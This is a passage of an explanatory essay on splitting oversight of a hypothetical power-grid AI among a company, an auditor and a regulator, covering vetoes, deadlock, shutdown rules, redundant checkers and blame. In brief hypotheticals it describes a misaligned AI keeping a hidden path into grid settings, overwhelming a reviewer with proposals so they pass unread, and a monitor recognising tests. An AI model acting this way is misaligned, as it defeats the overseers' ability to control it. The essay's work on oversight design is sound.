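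Most of the evidence for these measures comes from human cartels and simulated markets, not from AI systems that oversee each other. Idowu and colleagues also point out that a developer could slightly change a punished model and re-release it with a clean record. It is often hard to tell whether several systems meant to collude or learned the same profitable behaviour.

### When companies cooperate on safety

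Harmful collusion can be just as hard to distinguish from useful cooperation when the overseers are AI companies. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want to test each other's models and agree on safety standards, they have to talk. They might also agree to slow down if the tests reveal a serious danger.

Customers could fairly object to an agreement between companies to slow down, because they might pay the same price for weaker products and the companies could use safety as an excuse to protect their profits. But even if every company thinks slowing down would be safer, each may be unwilling to do it alone because its competitors would overtake it. An agreement would solve that problem, but agreements between competitors receive the most scrutiny under antitrust law.

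The law may even deter helpful cooperation more than harmful cooperation. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* explains that explicit collusion is illegal in the world's major economies, while tacit collusion is largely legal. Companies that openly agree on a safety limit create evidence that a plaintiff can use. They create almost none if they silently stop criticising each other's models, although that silence would make them much worse overseers.

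A government waiver from antitrust law could cover joint testing and sharing information about dangerous faults, but exclude agreements on prices or release dates. Such a waiver would not protect an agreed slowdown, the most controversial kind of cooperation. Regulators could instead publish guidance on which safety talks they are likely to tolerate, but customers could still sue.

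## When would divided control block a needed action?

Overseers who are too independent to collude may also struggle to agree on needed actions. Suppose seven bodies each hold a veto over changes to the grid software. If each independently approves a sound repair 90% of the time, all seven approve it only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). For nine in ten sound repairs to pass, each body would have to approve 98.5% of them. As with false alarms, correlated verdicts would reduce the problem. If all seven always agreed, the repair would pass 90% of the time.

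### Why distance can matter more than numbers

Real overseers decide whether to refuse a proposal by comparing it with what they will have if it fails. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) builds a theory of government on this comparison. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. Change becomes less likely as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move further apart, and as each becomes more united internally.

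On the grid, the AI system might be free to shift up to 50 megawatts without asking. The company would like a limit of 90, so it prefers anything between 50 and 130 to the present limit. The auditor would like 60 and accepts anything between 50 and 70, so the two could agree on any limit in that range. Adding a regulator who would like 55 narrows the range to between 50 and 60. But a regulator who would like 30 accepts only 10 to 50, so no change can satisfy all three.

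Adding a fourth overseer doesn't always make agreement harder. If the panel includes the first regulator, who prefers a limit of 55, a newcomer who prefers 70 will accept every limit that the other three could agree on. An overseer's internal unity matters mainly when a proposal covers several issues, because the company can then rework the proposal until some majority of a divided board accepts it.

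Rival overseers have conflicting interests by design, which could lead them to block a needed action. But they can compete to find faults while wanting the same things for the grid. An auditor paid a bonus for each confirmed fault, rather than for each refusal, has no reason to oppose a repair that passes every test.

### The price of agreement

Dividing control requires deciding how many overseers must agree. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of the 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent* by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, examines this choice for groups in general. In their account, a person is choosing a voting rule for a group. The more members must agree, the less often the group will do something that harms that person. But reaching agreement takes time and effort, which rise steeply as the rule approaches unanimity. The best rule minimises the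 sum of the expected harm and the burden of reaching agreement.

The table compares routine changes with changes that give the AI system more authority, in a hypothetical case with five overseers. The costs are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

| Overseers who must agree | Cost of deciding | Harm from routine changes | Total | Harm from changes in authority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
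| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 22 | 250 | 252 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 140 | 146 |
| 4 | 15 | 4 | 19 | 60 | 75 |
| 5 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Three approvals are best for routine changes, and five for changes in authority. Buchanan and Tullock likewise thought that different decisions need different rules. They expected people to insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could seriously harm them, and to accept less agreement for ordinary public services.

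When a decision needs nearly everyone's consent, it becomes hard to reach because of the hold-out problem. Each member can withhold a signature the others need and demand something in return. Say a repair to the grid would save the company $10 million and needs signatures from the company, the auditor and the regulator. If the auditor demands a contract worth $6 million and the regulator wants $6 million for a new inspection office, the company will abandon the repair. If the company needed only one of the two, neither could ask for much. Members can also demand things other than money. For example, the company might agree to remove a faulty update only if the auditor gave up some access to its records.

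In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where 20% of nearby property owners can block an exception to the zoning rules. Getting consent from 80% of owners is much easier than getting it from all of them, because a stubborn owner who refuses compensation may not find enough allies to block the change.

Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, tested whether requiring unanimity makes agreement harder. They had 48 Oxford students divide £20 in groups of three, with the money shrinking by 10% after each failed round. When two votes were enough, 87% of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70% when all three had to agree. Some of this gap arises because three votes are harder to get than two, but players with a veto also became harder to satisfy. They rejected 64% of offers of about 30% of the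 money, the least that standard theory says they should accept. Players without a veto rejected fewer such offers (48%), probably because they risked getting nothing in the next round.

The veto also protected individual players. Under unanimity, almost every proposal gave each player at least 30% of the money, while under majority rule, more than three-quarters of proposals in the last ten of the 15 games gave one player nothing. In a second experiment, Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, found that proposals failed more often in larger groups, and that unanimity caused extra delay in both small and large groups. These players were only dividing money, so overseers who mostly want a safe grid might hold out less.

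### What happens while the overseers disagree

In Buchanan and Tullock's model, the harm from group decisions falls to zero under unanimity because nobody has to accept a decision that hurts them. But a veto does not protect anyone from harm that continues when nothing changes. Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, argues that no political system can give everyone a right of consent, and quotes Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom's remark that "government inaction is as much a choice of policy as government action". Buchanan and Tullock count the value of lost agreements as a cost of deciding, so their method can include the harm from inaction, but only if whoever chooses the rule remembers to estimate it.

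Whether deadlock is dangerous depends on the default, meaning what happens if the overseers never decide. Suppose the AI system is off after a suspicious proposal, and all three overseers must agree to restart it. If they disagree, engineers have to run the power grid by hand, which costs an extra $2 million a day but is fairly safe in mild weather.

Suppose the system is running with the "tidying" change installed, and the auditor discovers the hidden path. All three overseers must agree to switch the system off, and the company refuses. If the system has a 5% chance each day of causing a $500 million blackout, the deadlock costs $25 million a day on average. The overseers are as divided as before, under the same rule, but this time the deadlock leaves a faulty system running.

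Switching the system off can be dangerous, even if it is usually the safe default. In a heatwave, engineers running the grid by hand might have a 10% chance each day of causing the same blackout. Stopping the system would then cost $52 million a day, more than leaving the fault in place. Switching it off could also become dangerous in ordinary weather if the engineers forgot how to run the grid without AI. An operator who relies on "off" as the safe default therefore has to keep them in practice.

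When waiting is safe, a veto can be better than a majority vote. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2022) studies groups that divide a sum of money which may grow if they wait. In theory, groups that need unanimity never settle too early, but groups that decide by majority sometimes do, and laboratory experiments supported this prediction. On the grid, a third overseer with a veto could stop two others from approving a change today when another week of tests would show how to improve it.

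### One overseer to stop, three to restart

If stopping is the safer default, it should need fewer votes than restarting. Suppose each of the grid's three overseers recognises 90% of dangerous faults, independently of the others. If any one of them can stop the system, they will stop it for 99.9% of these faults, compared with 73% if all three must agree. The one-vote rule also causes more false alarms, because a single overseer's mistake can stop the system.

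The rule also makes it easier to use a shutdown as a threat, the danger Critch and Krueger warned of. One bribed official, or a hacker with the official's password, could stop a system that hospitals depend on. With only three overseers, the official could also keep it off, because restarting would need the official's vote. On a panel of five, any three of the other four could restart the system.

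Another remedy is to let one overseer stop the system for 48 hours, after which it restarts unless a second overseer confirms the stop. The first overseer would need new evidence to stop it again. This limits the damage a hostile overseer can do, but a dangerous system could restart if an honest overseer needs three days to convince another.

### Paralysis in Poland

Requiring more votes can make an institution easier to corrupt. In *The Federalist 22*, Hamilton (1787) criticised the American Congress of the time, in which the most important decisions needed the votes of nine of the 13 states. A foreign power that wanted to keep America in a war could block a peace by winning over five states, whereas under a simple majority it would need seven. Hamilton compared Congress to the Polish parliament, where one vote could stop everything.

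From the mid-17th century, any deputy in the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth could end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had passed. This power, the *liberum veto*, helped nobles resist a stronger monarchy, but foreign governments learned to pay deputies to use it. Between 1697 and 1763, deputies broke up 28 sessions. By one count, Russia sponsored 11 of these, and Prussia and France sponsored seven each.

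This paralysis was especially harmful because Poland had few permanent taxes, so the central government struggled to raise money when parliament could not act. Its army stayed small while its neighbours' armies grew. Russia, Prussia and Austria took the first large pieces of its territory in 1772. Poland abolished the veto in 1791, but its neighbours soon forced it to undo the reform and had divided up the rest of the country by 1795.

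The veto may not have been the deepest cause. *Incredible commitment* (2025) argues that a few families had become so powerful that they had less interest in the state's survival and could not make believable promises to each other, while the king was too weak to settle their disputes. If so, abolishing the veto earlier might not have been enough.

The grid would have three overseers, whereas the Polish parliament had well over a hundred members, and a veto would block one proposal rather than cancel a whole session's work. But outsiders could still benefit from deadlock. A competitor might want repairs to stall. A misaligned AI system with a hidden path into the grid's settings would need to win over only one veto holder to keep the path open.

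### Vetoes in the Security Council

The United Nations Security Council resembles AI oversight in one respect, because a member with a veto may be the party under review. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution demanding that it withdraw from Ukraine. The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, passed a similar demand the following week with 141 votes in favour, but could not make it binding. Similarly, if an AI company could veto the shutdown of its own system, outsiders could condemn the system but not switch it off.

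The Council's experience also shows that the effect of a veto depends heavily on what happens when members don't agree. In 2014, the Council authorised aid convoys to enter Syria without the government's consent, but the authorisation lapsed unless members renewed it. This let Russia use its veto to reduce the approved crossings from four to one in 2020, and to block another renewal in 2023.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used the opposite default. If a party complained of a serious breach, the Council's earlier sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so Iran's allies could not veto their return. In September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany complained, the sanctions came back, though Russia and China disputed that this was lawful.

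The great powers would not join the United Nations without a veto, and enforcing a decision against one of them could lead to war. These reasons for a veto also apply to an agreement between the United States and China on AI chips, which either country could refuse to join without one, but not to a grid auditor, whose veto a legislature could remove.

### When OpenAI's board used its power

OpenAI's board was able to act in November 2023, but it could not make its decision last. On November 17, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and the staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days, the company had agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss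 him left the board.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it needed employees to keep the company running. Many of them had money at stake in a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. The board also gave few public reasons for the dismissal, which made it harder to win support.

A law firm's later review found that the board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether a board could stop a dangerous AI model. But a grid regulator could face the same difficulty. If only the company's engineers can run the grid by hand and they refuse, the regulator may have to let the AI system restart.

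### Acting before a committee can meet

AI systems can do a great deal of damage before three overseers can join a call to discuss stopping them. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes.

The grid's overseers could delegate some authority in advance, for example by letting the engineer on duty disconnect the AI system or restore the last approved version. This saves time, but the engineer may misjudge the problem. At Knight Capital, staff removed the new software from the servers where it was working correctly, which increased the losses. The company might also call a risky change an emergency to avoid review. The overseers could limit this authority to actions that are easy to reverse and require a report the next day.

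If a regulator has 48 hours to object to a repair and silence counts as approval, it can't block the repair by doing nothing. But an AI system could exploit this rule. If it submits 50 proposals a day and the regulator can review only ten, 40 will go through unread. Counting silence as refusal would stop those, but it would also block good repairs when the regulator is busy. The overseers could count silence as approval only for small repairs, and cap how many the system may submit.

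Automatic stops are the fastest option. A monitor could disconnect the AI system as soon as it tried to change a protected setting, without waiting for a vote. But the trigger can make the problem worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before the market closed, making prices fall faster. The rule closed the market twice in its first four days, and regulators suspended it.

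Restarting can also take much longer than stopping. When two large generators failed in Britain in August 2019, automatic equipment cut off about a million customers to protect the rest of the grid. Most had power again within an hour, but some trains had shut down automatically in response to the disturbance. Many of them could not move until a technician arrived, so passengers waited for hours after the power was back.

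## Who is answerable when several overseers let a failure through?

The earlier calculations of joint misses assumed that overseers work as carefully together as they do alone. If the auditor relaxes because the regulator will also review a change, adding a second overseer helps less than the formula predicts and could even let more harm through. Sharing the work also makes it hard to say, after a blackout, who should have caught the fault.

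### Why more guards can mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US government to post more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure, for three reasons:

- Every extra guard is another person who might help the attackers, and one insider can defeat all the others. This is a common-cause failure.
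- Guards may do less when they expect their colleagues to do the work, which Sagan calls shirking.
- Managers who feel safer may take more risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation.

On the grid, each extra overseer adds a set of passwords that someone could steal. Each overseer may also leave the hardest tests to the others, and the company may let its AI system propose bolder changes because three bodies will review them.

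Don Norman suspects in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently had switches installed upside down despite reviews by more than 100 people. But the number of reviewers is weak evidence of shirking, because all of them would also have missed a fault that was hard to see.

*Redundancy and Reliability* argues that free-riding can make a more redundant system less reliable. Suppose a thorough check costs an overseer $10,000 and finds every flaw, while a proposal that nobody checks costs each overseer $100,000 on average. A lone overseer will always check. With two, each would rather leave the work to the other, and they reach a balance when each skips one check in ten at random. Skipping then costs an overseer an average of $10,000 (10% of $100,000), the same as checking. As a result, 1% of proposals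 are checked by neither overseer.

With three overseers, nobody checks 3.2% of proposals, and with ten, nobody checks 7.7%. If a check costs *c*, an unchecked proposal costs each overseer *L*, and there are *n* overseers, the share that nobody checks is

(*c*/*L*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1))

This result depends on overseers who care only about the outcome, cannot agree on who will check, and leave no record of who checked. It also assumes that one check is enough, so it leaves out the main benefit of having several overseers.

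Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan had shown only that managers need to think carefully about how many guards to use. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's individual effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead tried lowering individual effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current value for each extra guard. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

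| Guards | 15 points lower each time | 15% lower each time | 5% lower each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn finds the percentage reductions more plausible because many sites use large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't think six guards are useless. Each guard can also be more effective in a larger force. Guards at some US plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, but a larger force might stay and fight. Nobody knows which column is closest to the truth, so Bunn recommended collecting data from mock attacks.

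Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated managers who hire more guards whenever security seems too low. When the simulation included insiders, security rose at first but fell again before reaching its target, because the managers hired more guards than they could supervise. They responded by hiring still more. Shirking alone did not reverse the gains, but it wasted much of the hiring, since doubling a force of ten in the model made it only 10% stronger. Overcompensation alone did not reduce security, though it left the sites more exposed to insiders.

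Ghaffarzadegan concluded that the simulation supported Sagan's first two mechanisms. The simulation used assumed strengths for each effect, not data from real guards, so it shows what could happen but not how often. Security reached its target when managers expanded their supervision along with the force. A government that adds auditors to the grid may likewise need more staff to check the auditors' work.

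### What happens when people check each other's work

Psychologists in Berlin have measured shirking. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants watched an automated process for failures while doing other tasks. Those who worked in pairs and expected only a team score found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and a pair's combined results were no better than one person's. When paired participants expected individual feedback, they worked as hard as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals.

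Cymek and Manzey (2022) studied people who check one after another, as the grid's overseers might. Their participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, reports that second checkers who could not see the first checker's verdicts worked as hard as people working alone. Those who saw verdicts from a highly reliable partner checked much less and missed more defects, an effect Cymek describes as very large. Pairs still found more defects than individuals, whether or not the second checker saw the first's verdicts.

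In the 2024 experiments, Cymek removed the other tasks and had participants search 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E, which appeared in a tenth of them. Individuals found 40% of the targets. Pairs whose members could not see each other's marks found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent people.

In another experiment, the second checkers saw marks they believed came from their partner. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the test and then stopped, which left nine targets unmarked.

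| | Working alone | First checker | Second checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| False alarms in the whole test | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Last nine targets found | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

Second checkers spent significantly less time than first checkers, but not significantly less than people working alone. A person's role had a large effect on time spent (a partial eta-squared of 0.16, where 0.14 usually counts as large). First checkers knew that a partner would see their marks, which may have made them more careful. Pairs found 67% of the last nine targets, compared with 36% for individuals, so the second check was worthwhile. The much larger loss of effort in 2022 may have come from the pressure of the other tasks.

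People may also check less carefully after a machine has checked. In *Lean back or lean in* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot that had marked 91 of the 96 defects. Of the five defects the robot missed, students who followed it found an average of 3.3, while those working alone found 4.2. Both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of every board, so the students who followed the robot probably looked at just as much but paid less attention. A log showing that the grid's auditor opened every file would not show how attentively the auditor read them.

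Suppose the grid's monitor misses 5% of harmful changes, and the auditor misses other people's mistakes as often as these students did. An auditor who worked as if alone would let through 16% of what the monitor missed, so 0.8% of harmful changes would get past both. An auditor who relied on the monitor would let through 34%, so 1.7% would get past both. Relying on the monitor roughly doubles the joint misses, but the auditor still stops most of what the monitor missed.

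All these experiments tested people. An AI monitor doesn't get bored, but once the company knows that an auditor will check later, it may give the monitor less computing power or set it to raise fewer alarms. The company would then be shirking, and the monitor's own records might not show it.

Individual feedback is also harder to give when harmful changes are rare, because a careless auditor may go years without meeting one. Airports deal with this by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. The grid's regulator could submit changes with known faults and score each overseer separately, as long as it made sure nobody could install those changes. However, an AI monitor might recognise the tests and behave differently on real proposals.

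### The problem of many hands

Overseers have more reason to shirk if nobody can work out afterwards who was at fault. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. Many officials contribute to a government's decisions, so it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result.

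Thompson preferred to judge each official by what they did or failed to do, what they could have known, and whether they had a real choice. Thompson rejected blaming the person at the top, who may have been unable to prevent the harm, and also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that lets careless officials hide among careful ones. On this view, an auditor who skipped a test is not excused by the regulator having skipped one too.

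The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The software had faults, the manufacturer had relied on it instead of mechanical safety locks, and hospital staff had grown used to frequent error messages. Nissenbaum added that people blame the computer, treat bugs as inevitable, and let software companies disclaim liability. The same three excuses could be used if an AI system caused a blackout.

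Sometimes one overseer was careless but outsiders cannot tell which, and better records would help. In other cases, every overseer may have done its job properly, but none had the duty to catch the fault. Records would then show only that this duty was never assigned, and the blame would belong to whoever designed the arrangement.

### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Both flights belonged to a coalition that protected the Kurds and kept Iraqi aircraft out of the area. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, and Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, describe several safeguards that should have prevented the attack:

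- The rules required fighters to search the zone before other aircraft entered. The helicopters had an exemption because they flew so often to a town just inside the zone, but nobody had told the fighter pilots about it.
- Controllers on a radar plane directed the traffic. One handled aircraft inside the zone and another handled those on the way there. The helicopters were inside the zone but still using the radio frequency for aircraft on the way.
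- The fighters could ask other aircraft for an electronic identification. The helicopters were sending the wrong code for the zone, and a separate friendly signal appeared only for about a second.
- An officer on the radar plane had the authority to stop an attack. The pilots had to report unidentified aircraft to this officer but did not.
- Each pilot flew past to look at the helicopters. The lead pilot mistook them for Iraqi ones and asked the other to confirm. The other replied "tally two", meaning only that he had seen two helicopters, and the lead pilot took this as agreement.

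The fighter pilots twice told the radar plane's crew that they had found unknown aircraft. The crew knew that the Black Hawks were in the area, but nobody told the pilots. According to an encyclopedia article, *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, the crew believed they were not responsible for controlling Army helicopters. The pilots may have taken the crew's silence to mean no friendly helicopters were there, while the crew could assume that the pilots would identify their targets before firing.

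Scott Snook, an Army officer who wrote a book about the case, describes practical drift, in which everyday practice slowly moves away from written procedure. A shortcut may work for the group that takes it but become dangerous when another group expects that group to follow the rules. On the grid, the company might turn off a troublesome alarm because the auditor tests for the same fault, while the auditor drops the test because the monitor has an alarm for it.

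Rivalry may have contributed to the accident, although the safeguards all belonged to one operation and were not rivals themselves. F-15 pilots competed with F-16 pilots, who were due to enter the zone soon. An official told GAO that this competition may have led to the rush to shoot. An overseer who earns a bonus for being the first to find a fault might also act before checking it properly.

The military investigated 14 officers and court-martialled one, the senior director on the radar plane, whom the court acquitted. Ten others received reprimands or milder letters, and three received no punishment. The Air Force later barred both pilots from flying for three years, and barred three of the radar crew from controlling aircraft for at least that long. It also made hundreds of corrections, such as adding helicopter flights to the daily schedule.

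These investigations did examine each officer's part, as Thompson recommended. But the original accident report cited a commander's mistaken claim that the officer on the radar plane had no authority to stop the attack. The head of the accident board also wrongly blamed the helicopters' code for the missing electronic reply. An Air Force official said that more than 130 separate mistakes contributed to the deaths. Assigning blame required deciding how much each mistake mattered, which was not necessary for correcting them.

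### When separated powers make blame clearer

Dividing power can also make officials easier to hold to account. The economists Torsten Persson, Gérard Roland and Guido Tabellini argued in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (1997) that dividing power helps voters if it sets officials against each other in the right way.

In their model, politicians can take public money for themselves, and voters can respond only by voting them out. Suppose a single ruler can take $10 million and lose office, or take less and stay. If the ruler values a dollar next term at 80 cents today, taking $2 million every term is worth as much as taking $10 million once, since 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10. To keep the ruler from taking everything, voters have to let the ruler take $2 million a term.

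Suppose an executive proposes the size of the budget, a legislature proposes how to spend it, and both must agree. If the executive gets no share of what the legislature diverts, it has no reason to ask for more money than public services need, and a smaller budget leaves less to divert. The executive also has no reason to support the legislature if the legislature exaggerates the cost of those services, so voters get better information than a single ruler would give them.

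Splitting power between two bodies works only if both must agree, their interests conflict, and voters can remove them. If each can draw on the budget without the other's consent, each will rush to take money before the other does, and voters may be worse off than under a single ruler. If the two share the proceeds, neither has a reason to restrain or expose the other.

In the grid example, an auditor who gains nothing from a quick launch has no reason to support the company's claim that a safety test would take six months. But the model only covers officials who deliberately serve themselves. Nobody gained by keeping the helicopters' position from the pilots, so giving the people who ran the safeguards opposing interests would probably not have led anyone to tell them.

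### Making the grid's overseers answerable

The simplest remedy is to name one overseer, perhaps the regulator, who must answer for every change made. The public then knows whom to question after a blackout. This also solves the free-riding problem if everyone knows that the lead overseer will check each proposal. But the others then have little reason to check anything, and anyone who wants to bribe an overseer knows which one to approach. The lead needs information as well as authority. The officer on the radar plane could have stopped the attack, but the pilots never reported to that officer. The rules would therefore have to require the company and the auditor to report what they find, and give the lead the power to demand more tests.

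Another remedy is to have each overseer submit a sealed verdict and list what it tested and what it did not. Sealed verdicts also make collusion harder, and Cymek's results suggest that they would prevent much of the shirking by those who check later. Revealing all the verdicts afterwards might make everyone more careful, as it seemed to do for the first checkers. The lists would show the overseers any gaps between their jobs, such as a test nobody had run, before they approved a change.

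Separate judgments mean more duplicated work and perhaps more false alarms. Cymek cites a Dutch breast-screening study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, in which pairs of radiologists found slightly more cancers when the second could not see the first's verdict, but also raised slightly more false alarms. Separate judgments could also delay an urgent repair, because the auditor could not use a warning from the monitor before submitting a judgment. In emergencies, the overseers might share what they know immediately and record who contributed what.

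Public records of votes would let outsiders judge each overseer over many decisions and help a good auditor build a reputation. But they could make gridlock worse. The record will show if the regulator approves a change that causes a blackout, but if the regulator blocks a repair and a substation fails in the heatwave, people may blame the weather. The record should therefore also show what happened after each refusal.

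Publicity can affect discussion too. The US Federal Reserve agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after a delay. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) found that less experienced members came better prepared afterwards but engaged less in debate. Publishing details of a fault could also help attackers, so the grid's overseers might publish their votes immediately and their reasons only after the repair.

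Joint liability would make all the overseers pay for a failure. Victims could get compensation without proving whose mistake caused the failure, and each overseer would have a reason to watch the others before anything went wrong. But sharing the damages weakens each overseer's reason to be careful. Suppose an extra test costs the auditor $300,000 and lowers the chance of a $500 million blackout by 0.1 percentage points, which reduces expected damages by $500,000. If three overseers share the damages equally, the test saves the auditor only about $167,000 on average, so a self-interested auditor will not run it.

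Making each overseer pay the full $500 million would correct this, but few auditing firms could afford it, and many would refuse the work. Joint liability also gives the overseers a shared interest in hiding what happened, since all of them save money if investigators blame the heatwave. A regulator could weaken that interest by exempting any overseer who gave a specific written warning that the others ignored. It could also penalise overseers whose warnings are usually baseless, to stop them from protecting themselves by warning about everything.
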